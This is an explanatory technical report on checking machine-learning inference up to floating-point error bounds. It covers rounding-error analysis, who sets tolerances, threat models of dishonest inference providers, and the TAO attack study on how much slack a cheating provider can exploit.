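# Security threat models for machine learning inference verified up to an error bound

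## What does it mean to check an inference up to an error bound?

Inference is the use of a trained neural network on new input, such as generating text from a prompt or labeling a photograph. The largest networks need hardware that few of their users own, so most users send their input to a company that runs the network and returns the output. Inference verification methods let someone outside that company establish that the output came from the agreed network and the given input. Most of these methods compare numbers, but computers that run the same calculation correctly still produce slightly different numbers, so a test for exact equality would reject results from an honest company. Many checks therefore accept any result within a stated distance of a reference result. This distance is the error bound, and a dishonest company can try to exploit the deviation it allows.

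The *provider* runs the model and may cheat. Papers also call it the prover or the proposer. The *verifier* decides whether to accept the provider's result, and may be the client or an auditor who acts for the client.

### What a client cannot see

A client of a hosted language model sees little besides the text of the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists hidden changes a provider can make, all of which save money: routing requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), skipping layers, truncating the context, or returning a cached answer to a similar earlier request.

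It is hard to tell from output text alone whether a model has been replaced by a quantized version. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate the outputs of four open models from those of the same models quantized to 8 bits. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what random guessing would give, although in earlier work the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models about 98% of the time. There is also evidence of substitution in practice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints from three resellers of indirect access to well-known proprietary models, and reports endpoints whose behavioural fingerprints match a different model from the one on sale.

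Some deviations have innocent causes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that some vendors of the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on a coarse measure of how the model calls tools. It also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) out of answers and went unnoticed for weeks. A numerical check detects only that a result is too far from the reference, so it cannot distinguish a bug from fraud.

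### Why honest results differ

Honest providers would fail a test that reran the same model on the same input and required the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one inference engine ran the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different outputs.

The trouble comes from floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest away. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which needs four digits, so the machine stores 100. The second 0.4 disappears in the same way, and the answer is 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, and stores 101. Both runs follow the rounding rules, and neither can return the exact sum, 100.8, because it needs four digits. Floating-point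 addition is therefore non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). The effect is easy to reproduce on ordinary computers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

Every entry of a matrix product in a neural network is a sum of this kind, called a reduction, often with thousands of terms. Several ordinary engineering choices change the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds those terms. Cankaya (2026) describes them in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a preprint from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The software library picks a kernel, a small GPU program, according to the shape of the matrices, and different kernels split the sum differently. A fused kernel merges several steps into one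 and adds new terms to a running total where separate kernels would each start from zero, so rounding happens at different points. A server processes many clients' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes the matrix shape and with it the choice of kernel. GPU generations differ in how many products their circuits add at once and in how they approximate exponentials and square roots. Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by size of effect, with number format first, then the implementation of attention, then the GPU model, and batch size among the smaller causes.

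Thinking Machines Lab found that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits each time. For the usual operations of a language model, it rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel threads finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. It attributes the variation to changes in server load, which alter the batch size, something a client neither controls nor sees. Cankaya's tests support this. The only truly random variation he found came from certain kernels for integer-quantized models, which use atomic additions that let threads add in order of arrival. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats the variation as intrinsic to production GPUs and builds its protocol around it. On either view, a verifier who does not know the provider's exact hardware, software and batch size has to expect honest answers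 to vary.

Tiny numerical differences between runs can change the text a language model generates. The model scores every possible next token, and with sampling switched off the program picks the token with the highest score. When the top two scores differ by less than the tolerated error (a *near-tie*), adding numbers in a different order can change which token is picked, and each run then continues from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% across these combinations in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, and reasoning models diverged on almost every problem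 within about the first 100 tokens. The effect largely disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

### How large can an honest error be?

Numerical analysts have a standard way to describe rounding, and Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, apply it to neural networks. Write fl(x op y) for the result that the machine stores when it adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides x and y. Then

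fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

The number u is the *unit roundoff*, the largest relative error of one correctly rounded operation. It is 2^-24 (about 6 × 10^-8) in 32-bit floating point, 2^-8 (about 0.4%) in BF16, and 0.5% on the three-digit decimal machine. Exponentials and other special functions also have a limit on their relative error, but it is somewhat larger than u and depends on the hardware and its library.

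Over a chain of n operations the factors (1 + d) multiply, and their product differs from 1 by at most

γ_n = nu / (1 − nu), provided that nu < 1.

A sum of n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so its error in any order is at most γ_(n−1) times the sum of the numbers' magnitudes. In the three-digit example, γ_2 is about 0.0101 and the magnitudes add up to 100.8, so the limit is roughly 1.02. Both honest answers, 100 and 101, are within 1.02 of the exact sum, 100.8, but so is 99.8, which no order of these additions can produce.

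The worst-case limit becomes very loose for long sums because it allows for every rounding error going the same way, whereas in practice the errors partly cancel. If each error averages zero whatever errors came before it, Beuzeville and colleagues can replace n with something close to λ√n, and the tighter limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2). For a sum of 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case limit is about 2.4 × 10^-4 times the sum of the terms' magnitudes. With λ = 4, the probabilistic limit is about 1.5 × 10^-5 times that sum, sixteen times smaller, and holds with probability above 99.9%. Unlike the worst-case limit, it relies on the assumption that the errors average zero.

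### Operators, commitments and slack

A verifier can apply an error bound to the final output or to intermediate steps. An *operator* is one step of a network that works on tensors (arrays of numbers), such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. To check a single operator, the verifier takes the inputs that the provider reports for it, recomputes only that operator and compares the outputs. Both computations use the same inputs, so rounding differences from earlier layers do not add to the difference between the outputs.

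Such a comparison is meaningful only if both sides agree on which network they mean. They can establish this with a *commitment*, a published cryptographic value that fixes the weights, the graph (the operators and how they connect) or the results, without necessarily revealing them. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string such that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. A provider who has committed to its weights cannot later swap in a cheaper model and claim that it was the original. Song's commitment also covers number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens, since a provider could save money by changing any of them.

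The *error bound* is the largest deviation from a reference result that the verifier accepts. It can be a *worst-case bound*, derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic as above, or a *calibrated threshold*, set from the differences measured between honest runs. Either kind of bound usually exceeds the deviation that honest runs show, and the gap is the *slack*. In the three-digit example, honest runs miss the exact sum by at most 0.8 and the bound is 1.02, so the slack is 0.22. It is small because the sum has only three terms.

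*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which concerns training models on untrusted GPUs, points out that a dishonest GPU can exploit any tolerance the verifier allows for honest discrepancies, because on that step the verifier cannot distinguish a submission within the tolerance from an honest one. The size of honest discrepancies also varies from step to step. A tolerance close to the typical discrepancy rejects honest runs on the rare steps where the discrepancy is large, while a tolerance wide enough for those steps lets a cheater deviate by the same amount on every other step.

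### A guarantee with two thresholds

Two properties describe how good a check is. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts honest results. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects results outside the stated guarantee, except with a stated small probability. In exact arithmetic, both properties use the same boundary between correct and incorrect results, but with rounding, each needs its own.

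*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on interactive proofs, gives the clearest definition. Let C(x) be the exact output of a computation on input x, let y be the output the provider claims, and fix two thresholds D0 < D. If |y − C(x)| ≤ D0, an honest provider must pass. If |y − C(x)| > D, the verifier must reject with high probability, whatever the provider does. If the error is between D0 and D, the claim may pass or fail.

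Suppose the verifier accepts any result within t of its own recomputation, which itself lies within r of the exact value. Every result within t − r of the exact value then passes, and every result more than t + r away fails. In the middle zone between these limits, the outcome depends on the verifier's own rounding errors. For example, suppose both parties know only that an honest sum on the three-digit machine lies within 0.8 of the exact one. The smallest t that guarantees every honest sum passes is 1.6. With that tolerance, a cheater is certain to be caught only if the result is more than 2.4 from the exact sum, which is three times the largest honest error.

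The ratio of D to D0 can be far larger than three in a real protocol. In the construction by Das and colleagues, the number of extra digits that suffices for the honest provider grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so a deep circuit with a tight D needs much finer arithmetic than the output alone would suggest. That construction builds on *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, in which Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues found that soundness also depends on the size of the error. A claim whose error is large compared with the verifier's tolerance is unlikely to be accepted, but the assurance weakens as the error shrinks towards the tolerance.

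Many practical checks offer less than this. Karvonen and colleagues average a score over many tokens and flag a provider whose average exceeds a threshold taken from honest runs. They measure completeness by the rate of false alarms, and soundness by how well the score separates honest runs from particular deviations, including 4-bit quantization and a wrong random seed. These results are good evidence about the deviations tested, but they do not establish a D that holds against every strategy a provider might try.

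### Ways of checking

In recomputation with tolerance, the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the provider's output and measures the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues find that more than 98% of tokens match exactly when both sides share the random seed for sampling. With activation fingerprints, the provider sends its answer with a compressed record of the network's intermediate values, such as the 128 largest values of the last hidden layer in TOPLOC, and the verifier recomputes and compares them. In a dispute game, results stand unless someone challenges them. *EigenAI* (2026) resolves a challenge by re-execution and a financial penalty, while TAO narrows the dispute to one operator. Cryptographic proofs let the provider prove that it carried out a computation, which in most systems is a fixed-point or integer version of the model. Trusted hardware signs a statement about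 which program ran inside a protected part of the chip, so the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

The choice between them depends largely on what the verifier can access. Song points out that recomputation and fingerprints work when the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the sampling seed, and that the client of a closed commercial model has none of these in full.

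## Who sets the bound, and what may the adversary control?

Published systems take the error bound from one of four sources: a formula evaluated on the data, thresholds that the model's owner publishes, the verifier's own measurements, or rounding rules that the provider declares for its own software.

### A formula evaluated on the operator's inputs

In TAO, Yao and colleagues compute an error bound for each operator from its input values. They break the operator into elementary steps and update the bound after each one. The new bound is the error already in the step's inputs, scaled by the step's sensitivity to them, plus the step's own rounding error, which is usually at most the unit roundoff u times the size of the result. A softmax, for example, subtracts the largest score m from every score x, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides. The subtraction contributes an error of at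 most u(|x| + |m|). The exponential multiplies that error by its own value and adds a rounding term. The sum and the division then carry the error forward and add their own rounding terms.

Nobody chooses the error bounds, so nobody can loosen them by misreporting a measurement. The verifier still has to trust that the hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, that the chip maker's stated error limits for exponentials and similar functions are correct, and that no value overflows or underflows. Yao and colleagues prefer the probabilistic form of the bound. If rounding errors do not behave as it assumes, the bound is too tight and honest providers can fail the check.

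A provider may be able to influence the inputs to the formula. If the three-digit machine adds 1000, −1000 and 1, the exact sum is 1, and honest runs return 1 or 0 depending on the order. The magnitudes add up to 2,001, so the worst-case limit is about 20.2, and a claim of 21 passes. In principle, a provider could widen the bound on one step by steering earlier steps towards large numbers that cancel. TAO restricts this because, before the final check, the *challenger* (a party who reran the model and disputes the result) has already accepted everything that came before the disputed operator.

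The same example shows why the bound has to depend on the inputs. The honest answer 0 differs from the exact sum by 100%, so a verifier with any fixed percentage tolerance below that would reject it. Song proves a more general version of this point and computes a separate bound for each step that the verifier checks.

### Thresholds from the model's owner

TAO's second bound is a calibrated threshold. The model's owner runs sample inputs (50 per model in the paper) on four types of GPU and compares each operator's outputs between every pair of GPUs. For each operator, the owner records percentiles of the differences, keeps the largest value of each percentile over all pairs and inputs, and multiplies it by three as a safety margin.

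The verifier must trust that these numbers come from honest runs on representative inputs. Yao and colleagues list five roles in their protocol: user, provider, challenger, coordinator and committee. The model owner sets the thresholds but is not one of these roles, so the stated assumptions do not cover it.

An owner who also runs the model, or who sides with a provider, gains from inflated thresholds, because challengers use them to decide whether to open a dispute and the committee uses them to vote on the last disputed operator. If the thresholds are too tight, honest providers lose disputes, and an owner posing as a challenger can collect a share of their forfeited deposits. Yao and colleagues note that others can easily check a calibration afterwards. This is plausible for an open model, since anyone with the same GPUs can repeat the runs, but none of the protocol's four phases requires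 anyone to do so.

### Calibration by the verifier

Karvonen and colleagues let the verifier set the threshold, using a calibration set that it generates with the agreed model and settings on hardware it trusts. Neither the owner nor the provider has any part in setting it. The verifier must trust its own reference implementation and decide which other implementations count as honest.

Deciding which deviations to tolerate can be hard. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, HuggingFace's widely used software differed from the reference about as much as a run that stored the attention cache in 8 bits, which is one of the money-saving changes the method is meant to catch. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of their main honest pool, and they write that users have to decide whether to accept such differences. They also suggest a simpler approach, in which the verifier applies a controlled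 change, such as the 8-bit cache, to its own reference model and treats the resulting deviation as tolerated noise. A verifier who does this agrees in advance to accept that money-saving change.

A dishonest provider gains from a wide honest pool, so it has a reason to argue that its own noisy software belongs there. If the pool is narrow, a dishonest verifier can reject correct work and refuse to pay for it. A client who only wants to know what it is buying has little reason to cheat this way, but the risk is greater when a third party acts on the verifier's verdict.

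### Rounding rules declared by the provider

Outsiders cannot calibrate on a closed model because they do not have the weights. In FlashProve-Next, Song therefore has the provider declare how its kernels round. Makers of hardware or kernels publish tables of *rounding contracts*. Each contract limits the error of one kind of operator in one number format, for a given chip and library version. The provider chooses contracts from these tables and commits to them together with the weights. The proof then derives a bound for each sampled step from the contract and the step's actual inputs.

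The provider has an incentive to declare less accurate arithmetic than its hardware performs, because doing so widens the error bound. The bound on a sum's rounding error grows with the sum's depth, which is the longest chain of additions that any term passes through. Adding 4,096 terms one after another gives a depth of 4,095, while adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, gives a depth of 12. A provider that adds in pairs but declares sequential addition gets a bound about 340 times wider than it needs.

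Song sets a public cap on how loose any contract can be. He calculates the chance of catching a cheat as if the provider had declared the loosest contract that the cap allows. The cap requires, for instance, that matrix products keep their partial sums in 32 bits. Song trusts neither the provider nor the hardware makers, so the protection depends on how tight the cap is and on whoever sets it. If a contract is too tight, an honest provider's kernel can break it, and the provider can then fail the check. Song treats the claim that real kernels meet their contracts as a hypothesis.

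FlashProve-Next has a second tolerance. The verifier checks a random sample of the work, and the guarantee allows a stated share to fall outside the error bound. At the default setting of one half, a provider can skip almost half of the computation in each category of work, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, in every response and still pass. Song chose this default to address coarse cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model. Lowering the share to one tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving overhead by a factor of about 6.6.

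### Approximation inside an exact proof

A cryptographic proof can contain an approximation even if it allows no tolerance on the result. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider proves each layer of a language model separately. The arithmetic of the proof cannot express functions such as the exponential directly, so the provider looks up their values in tables of 65,536 entries. The designer of the proof system fixes the resulting deviation once for every provider, and a verifier can recompute the tables from the functions they represent.

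Wang reports average relative errors of 0.02–0.03% for two of the tabulated functions and a relative change below 10^-4 in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The provider proves that it ran the tabulated version of the network, which differs slightly from the same weights run in floating point.

### What the adversary wants

Most of the cheating these papers describe saves computation. Yao and colleagues call this "cheap cheating" and expect that model swaps and undeclared quantization will typically produce errors far outside even their loose formula bound.

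A provider can also run the full computation and then tamper with the answer, which Yao and colleagues call targeted cheating. In one of their examples, a provider alters the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent content) behind an advertising system so that advertisements appear next to irrelevant products. Such an attack needs only a small change in the right place, so it depends on slack much more than cheap cheating does. Yao and colleagues argue that targeted cheating costs far more than the fee for the task, but someone outside the protocol might pay more than the fee for a particular output. Song excludes from his guarantee small changes to the output tokens by a provider that has done the full computation.

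The third aim, held by whoever supplies the weights, is to get a harmful model accepted. Song cites work in which poisoned weights turn harmless rounding differences between software systems into different outputs. In this case the provider may be entirely honest, and every numerical check passes.

### Five places where a deviation can hide

A provider can hide a deviation in the slack of a bound that correctly covers honest runs. In the attack study by Yao and colleagues, a provider that tried this changed a small share of an 8-billion-parameter model's next-token predictions under the probabilistic formula and none under the calibrated thresholds.

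An adversary can exploit the slack in a valid error bound, and it can also exploit a bound that someone has set too wide, through poor measurement or on purpose. Recalibration can correct a bound that is too wide, but the slack in a valid bound remains as long as the method stays the same.

TAO bounds the error of each operator separately because carrying error limits through a whole deep network would be impractical. An adversary can therefore spread small deviations across many operators, and the models in the study have between 1,000 and 5,000 of them. Bounding each deviation does not by itself limit their combined effect on the final answer.

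Activation fingerprints show whether the reported internal values fit the text, but not how the provider chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it to produce the fingerprints, and get a perfect score.

Finally, the deviation can be in the committed model itself. The verifier's reference then has the same flaw, so comparing the two reveals nothing.

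### Four threat models

A threat model states what an adversary can do and whom the defender trusts. The table compares the models behind four systems.

| | Yao and colleagues (TAO) | Karvonen and colleagues (DiFR) | Song (FlashProve-Next) | Wang (NanoZK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be malicious? | The provider; challengers may be dishonest too | The provider, with no formal definition of its powers | The provider, possibly together with some of its clients | The provider, within the limits of feasible computation |
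| What does the adversary know? | Weights, input, thresholds and the rules for splitting up a dispute | No formal statement; in one test the provider tunes its sampling temperature to fool a simpler score | Weights, keys and user data; it also chooses the configuration | The whole checking procedure, if the verifier checks every layer |
| What do the parties commit to? | Weights, graph and thresholds; then the input and output of each run | No cryptographic commitment; a specification names the model, precision, sampling settings and seed | Weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and rounding contracts; then a record of each run | Weights; then the values passed between layers and the output |
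| May it retry? | No explicit rule; a lost dispute costs money | No explicit rule | Yes, up to 2^64 tries over the life of the service | No explicit limit; the guarantee covers any feasible attack |
| Who must be honest? | A majority of the committee, and the coordinator | The verifier, with trusted hardware and a trusted reference implementation | Nobody, given the cryptographic assumptions | Nobody, given the cryptographic assumptions and a check of every layer |

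Retrying matters whenever a proof covers only a sample of the work. In FlashProve-Next's default mode, a hash of the provider's own commitments selects the sample, so the verifier need not take part. A provider who dislikes the selection can change a random value in its commitment and privately draw another sample. If half of the work is bad, k samples all miss it with probability 2^-k. Over 2^64 tries, the chance of at least one success is at most 2^64 × 2^-k, so limiting it to 2^-40 requires k to be at least 104. The default mode uses 105 samples in each of three pools, or 315 in total. A lighter mode takes its randomness from an external seed, allows for 2^30 tries and a failure probability of 2^-20, and needs 153 samples.

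A provider can also cheat more easily if it knows in advance what the verifier will check. Wang lets an auditor check only some layers to save effort, and warns that a provider who knows which ones can tamper freely with the others. The auditor should therefore choose the layers only after the provider has committed to the values passed between layers. If the auditor then picks half of the layers at random, it catches tampering with a single layer about half the time, and five independent audits catch a provider who keeps tampering about 97% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own method. A client without the sampling seed can still check answers generated without random sampling, but a provider who knows this can run the proper model for those requests and a degraded one for the rest.

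TAO's attack study tests a narrower adversary than its protocol must handle. Yao and colleagues state that they do not assume honest challengers, but in the study every party except the provider follows the rules. The simulated provider knows the thresholds and can alter intermediate values, but it cannot change the weights or the graph, or influence how committee members are chosen.

The study therefore does not test collusion. A challenger working for the provider could open a dispute, steer it towards an operator that the provider computed correctly, and lose on purpose. Under the published rule for the final check, the computation then counts as accepted unless the coordinator lets someone else open a second dispute. The study also does not consider a dishonest model owner, whose thresholds every other party would follow.

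### What a commitment establishes

Three of the four systems rely on commitments, usually Merkle trees. The party making the commitment hashes each piece of data, then repeatedly hashes the results together in groups until one short value, the root, remains. Changing any piece changes the root, and a few intermediate hashes are enough to prove that a given piece belongs to the tree. In TAO, one tree covers the weights and another covers the graph. The thresholds are part of the same model commitment, so nobody can adjust them once a dispute has begun.

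A commitment to a threshold shows that the number has not changed, but not that the owner measured it on honest runs or that the sample inputs resembled real use. Similarly, a TAO provider commits to a declared device type and kernel versions, but may have run something else. Song says that his proofs concern possession of a valid record of the computation and do not show which GPU produced it.

A commitment to weights also does not establish their quality. Song requires a one-time proof that the committed weights are well formed. Among other things, this proof stops a provider from coarsening the weights by choosing a poor scale when converting them for use in the proofs. It does not cover the model's training or behavior, and Song places hidden backdoors outside what verifiable inference can address. Wang likewise excludes data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed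 to make a model fail.

The committed model may not be the one advertised. A client can check an open model by computing the root from the public weights and comparing it with the commitment, but has nothing to compare for a closed model. Song's proofs hide the number format along with the weights by design, so a provider who committed to a 4-bit version from the start could pass every check while advertising the original.

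## How much can an attacker change inside a valid bound?

A valid error bound covers every honest run, so a cheater can change results only within the slack it leaves. Floating-point arithmetic largely determines how wide that slack is. Experiments are needed to show whether a provider can use it to change an answer, and the most direct evidence here comes from the TAO protocol. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) first circulated the protocol as NAO in *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks*, then renamed it TAO in the later version for EuroSys 2026, a computer systems conference.

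### Deriving the bound for a sum

Suppose a machine adds n numbers, x_1 to x_n, from left to right, and let d_k be the relative rounding error of the addition that brings in x_k. Rounding multiplies the whole running total by (1 + d_k), including every number already in it. By the end, x_1 and x_2 have each collected n − 1 of these factors, x_3 has collected n − 2, and x_n has collected one. The stored result is therefore

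ŝ = (x_1 + x_2)(1 + d_2)(1 + d_3)…(1 + d_n) + x_3(1 + d_3)…(1 + d_n) + … + x_n(1 + d_n).

A product of m such factors is at most (1 + u)^m. Since 1 + u is less than 1/(1 − u), and (1 − u)^m is at least 1 − mu, the product is at most 1/(1 − mu). It exceeds 1 by at most

1/(1 − mu) − 1 = mu/(1 − mu) = γ_m,

and it falls short of 1 by at most mu, which is slightly less. Taking the largest count, m = n − 1, for every number gives the familiar worst-case bound on the distance from the exact sum s:

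|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_(n−1) × (|x_1| + … + |x_n|).

In any other order, each number still passes through at most n − 1 additions, so the same bound holds. A verifier can therefore use the bound without knowing the order in which the provider's GPU adds.

A second way of writing the error makes the slack easier to see. Products of two rounding errors are tiny, and without them

ŝ − s ≈ d_2 s_2 + d_3 s_3 + … + d_n s_n,

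where s_k is the running total after k numbers. Besides assuming that all the rounding errors are as large as possible and push the same way, the worst-case bound assumes that every running total is as large as the sum of all the magnitudes. An honest run rarely comes close to either condition.

### Why honest errors are much smaller

The probabilistic limit grows with √n because most rounding errors offset each other. It is derived from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a theorem about sums of bounded random steps that average zero. Yao and colleagues set the inequality's parameter λ to 4, which gives a limit of about 4u√n times the sum of the magnitudes, with 99.93% confidence.

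For 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilistic limit is the 1.5 × 10^-5 given earlier, and the worst-case limit is 2.4 × 10^-4, which is 16 times larger. For a sum of n terms, the ratio is √n/4, so it grows with the length of the sum. For sums of 16 terms or fewer, the probabilistic limit is no tighter than the worst-case one.

The stated confidence applies to one sum, but a single operator's output can contain a million sums. A failure rate of 0.07% would put at most about 670 of them outside the bound on an honest run. Honest failures should be much rarer than that, because real errors are usually far below the bound.

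The assumption that errors average zero is harder to confirm. Beuzeville and colleagues note that it provably holds for stochastic rounding, in which the machine rounds up or down at random so that the average error is zero. GPUs normally round to the nearest value, for which this remains a modeling assumption. It also applies only to honest arithmetic, since a provider who deliberately adds a deviation can push every entry in a harmful direction, up to the limit.

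Honest errors are even smaller when positive and negative numbers cancel. For 4,096 numbers of size about 1 with random signs, the magnitudes add up to about 4,096, so the worst-case bound allows an error of about 1.0 and the probabilistic bound allows about 0.06. But the running total after k numbers is typically only about √k in size, so it ends near 64. If the rounding errors are as large as possible but random in direction, the second formula gives a typical error of about 0.00017, which is about 360 times smaller than the probabilistic bound and nearly 6,000 times smaller than the worst-case bound. A verifier cannot simply use the smaller figure, because the running totals depend on the order of addition, which it does not know.

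Yao and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in real networks. In the language model BERT-large, the average difference between GPUs was at most 10^-6 for 80% of operators, while the formula bound was most often about 10^-3. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, the differences were mostly between 10^-6 and 10^-5 and the bounds between 10^-3 and 10^-2. Yao and colleagues put the gap for both models at a factor of 100 to 1,000. In ResNet-152, which labels images, differences and bounds were both around 10^-5, although some bounds were much looser. The differences measure how closely honest GPUs agree with each other, not how close any of them comes to the exact result.

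### What TAO's two checks permit

Write Δ_j for the amount by which a provider changes entry j of an operator's output. TAO's formula gives each entry its own limit τ_j, which depends on the operator's inputs. The provider passes this check if

|Δ_j| ≤ τ_j for every entry j.

Yao and colleagues derived such formulas for softmax and about 35 other common operators. They run the network in 32-bit arithmetic and calculate the limits in 64-bit arithmetic. The formulas keep only first-order terms and ignore rounding in the limits themselves, so even the deterministic version is not strictly a worst-case bound, although the neglected terms are very small at 32-bit precision.

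The calibrated thresholds instead cap the deviations at roughly every fifth percentile, from the smallest to the largest. The caps come from 300 comparisons per operator, which the owner gets by running 50 inputs on four GPU types (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). These 50 inputs may not represent later use well, but even perfectly measured caps would leave the provider some freedom to deviate.

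In the attack study, Yao and colleagues join the caps with straight lines to form a curve C. Let Q(r) be the deviation at rank r when the provider's deviations are in order of size, with r = 0 for the smallest and r = 1 for the largest. The provider passes if

Q(r) ≤ C(r) for every r from 0 to 1.

Percentile caps limit how many entries can deviate by a given amount, but not which ones. Suppose an operator's output has 10,000 entries, with a cap of 10^-5 at the 99th percentile and 10^-4 at the maximum. The provider can change about 100 entries by between 10^-5 and 10^-4, and can choose the 100 that most affect the final answer. In honest runs, the largest differences may always occur in entries that hardly affect the answer, but the check does not record their positions.

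For this reason, the calibrated check can be looser than the formula on some entries. If an entry comes from very small inputs, the formula might limit its deviation to 10^-8, while the calibrated check in the example would accept 10^-4. Applying both checks to the same operator would reject the larger deviation. Over a whole tensor, the calibrated thresholds are much tighter than the formula for the two language models.

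### The attack study

Yao and colleagues used three models to test how far a provider could exploit each permitted set. BERT-large sorted texts into categories, ResNet-152 labeled photographs, and Qwen3-8B predicted the next token after reading the first tenth of a web text.

For each input, the researchers ranked the wrong answers by how far their scores fell below that of the model's own choice. They split this ranking into fifths and drew one target at random from each. They tested the formula bounds on 500 inputs (2,500 targets) and the calibrated thresholds on 250 inputs (1,250 targets).

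The simulated provider then searched for deviations that would raise the target's score above the other score. The search used gradients, which measure how the gap between the two scores responds to a small change at each operator, and cut back any deviation that left the permitted set. The provider could alter many operators at once, provided each alteration passed its own check. The table gives the range of success rates across the five groups of targets.

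| Permitted set | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic formula | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic formula | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Probabilistic formula at half size | 0% | 0% | 0.2–0.8% |
| Calibrated thresholds at 1, 2 and 3 times their size | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the deterministic formula, the rates are highest for the targets closest to the model's own choice, at 58.6% for BERT-large and 12.6% for Qwen3-8B. The averages across the five groups are 30.6% and 9.1%. Under the probabilistic formula, the average for Qwen3-8B is 1.5%, or 38 of 2,500 targets. A verifier who relied on the deterministic formula alone would therefore accept many wrong answers from a determined provider, even though the formula correctly covers honest rounding.

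Attacks generally made more progress where the bounds left more slack. ResNet-152, where the bounds exceeded the measured differences least, resisted every attack. On BERT-large, failed attacks narrowed the gap to the nearest targets by an average of 8.34 points under the deterministic formula and 0.71 under the probabilistic one. That ratio of about 12 is of the same order as the factor of 16 between the two formulas for a sum of 4,096 terms.

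Slack alone does not explain which models were easier to fool. BERT-large was easier to fool than Qwen3-8B under the deterministic formula, but only Qwen3-8B could be fooled under the probabilistic one. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models can be more sensitive to small changes in their scores, but three models of different kinds are too few to test that explanation.

The text and the table disagree in two places. The text gives a success rate of up to 0.6% on Qwen3-8B at half the probabilistic bound, but the table shows 0.8% for the middle group, or four of 500 targets rather than three. The text also has no successful attacks on BERT-large under the formula bounds, but this is true only of the probabilistic version. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the results.

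Halving the probabilistic bound cut the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 1.5% to about 0.5%. Yao and colleagues include this test only as a diagnostic, because an honest provider would fail if its rounding error exceeded the halved bound. The calibrated thresholds are far tighter, and in a separate test on 1,000 honest inputs they never led to a dispute. That test provides little evidence about hardware not included in the calibration.

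### How much does a result of zero establish?

The zero success rate under calibrated thresholds is a real improvement over the probabilistic formula. At the formula's 1.5% rate, attacks on Qwen3-8B would have reached about 19 of the 1,250 targets. The tests also cover the thresholds that TAO uses. Yao and colleagues use α for both the safety factor of three and the scale in the table, so the row for three times the size may describe either the deployed thresholds or thresholds three times looser. The success rate at the deployed thresholds is zero on either reading.

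An attack that never succeeds in a sample may still have a small success rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N (the rule of three). If all 1,250 targets were independent, the data would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.24%. But the five targets for each input share the same text or image and the same internal values, so they are not fully independent. If only the 250 inputs count as independent, the limit rises to 1.2%.

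These limits apply to each model separately and to inputs like those in the test. They also assume each target is drawn at random, whereas a provider can wait for a request on which an attack works. A language model's answer gives the provider many chances, because changing one token changes the text that follows. If 0.24% of tokens could be changed and tokens were independent, about 70% of 500-token answers would contain at least one such token. The study tested single predictions and did not measure the rate for whole answers.

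A gradient search can fail even when a harmful deviation exists, because it follows local improvements and can miss a combination of changes that a better method would find. In the nearest group for Qwen3-8B, the failed attacks under the deterministic formula closed 98% of the gap on average. The stopping rule ends a search once the remaining gap is tiny and has almost stopped changing, so it may have counted some near-successes as failures. The 12.6% is therefore better read as a minimum. Under calibrated thresholds, the searches closed only about 4% of the gap at the original scale and 11% at three times that scale, which suggests a real margin for those targets.

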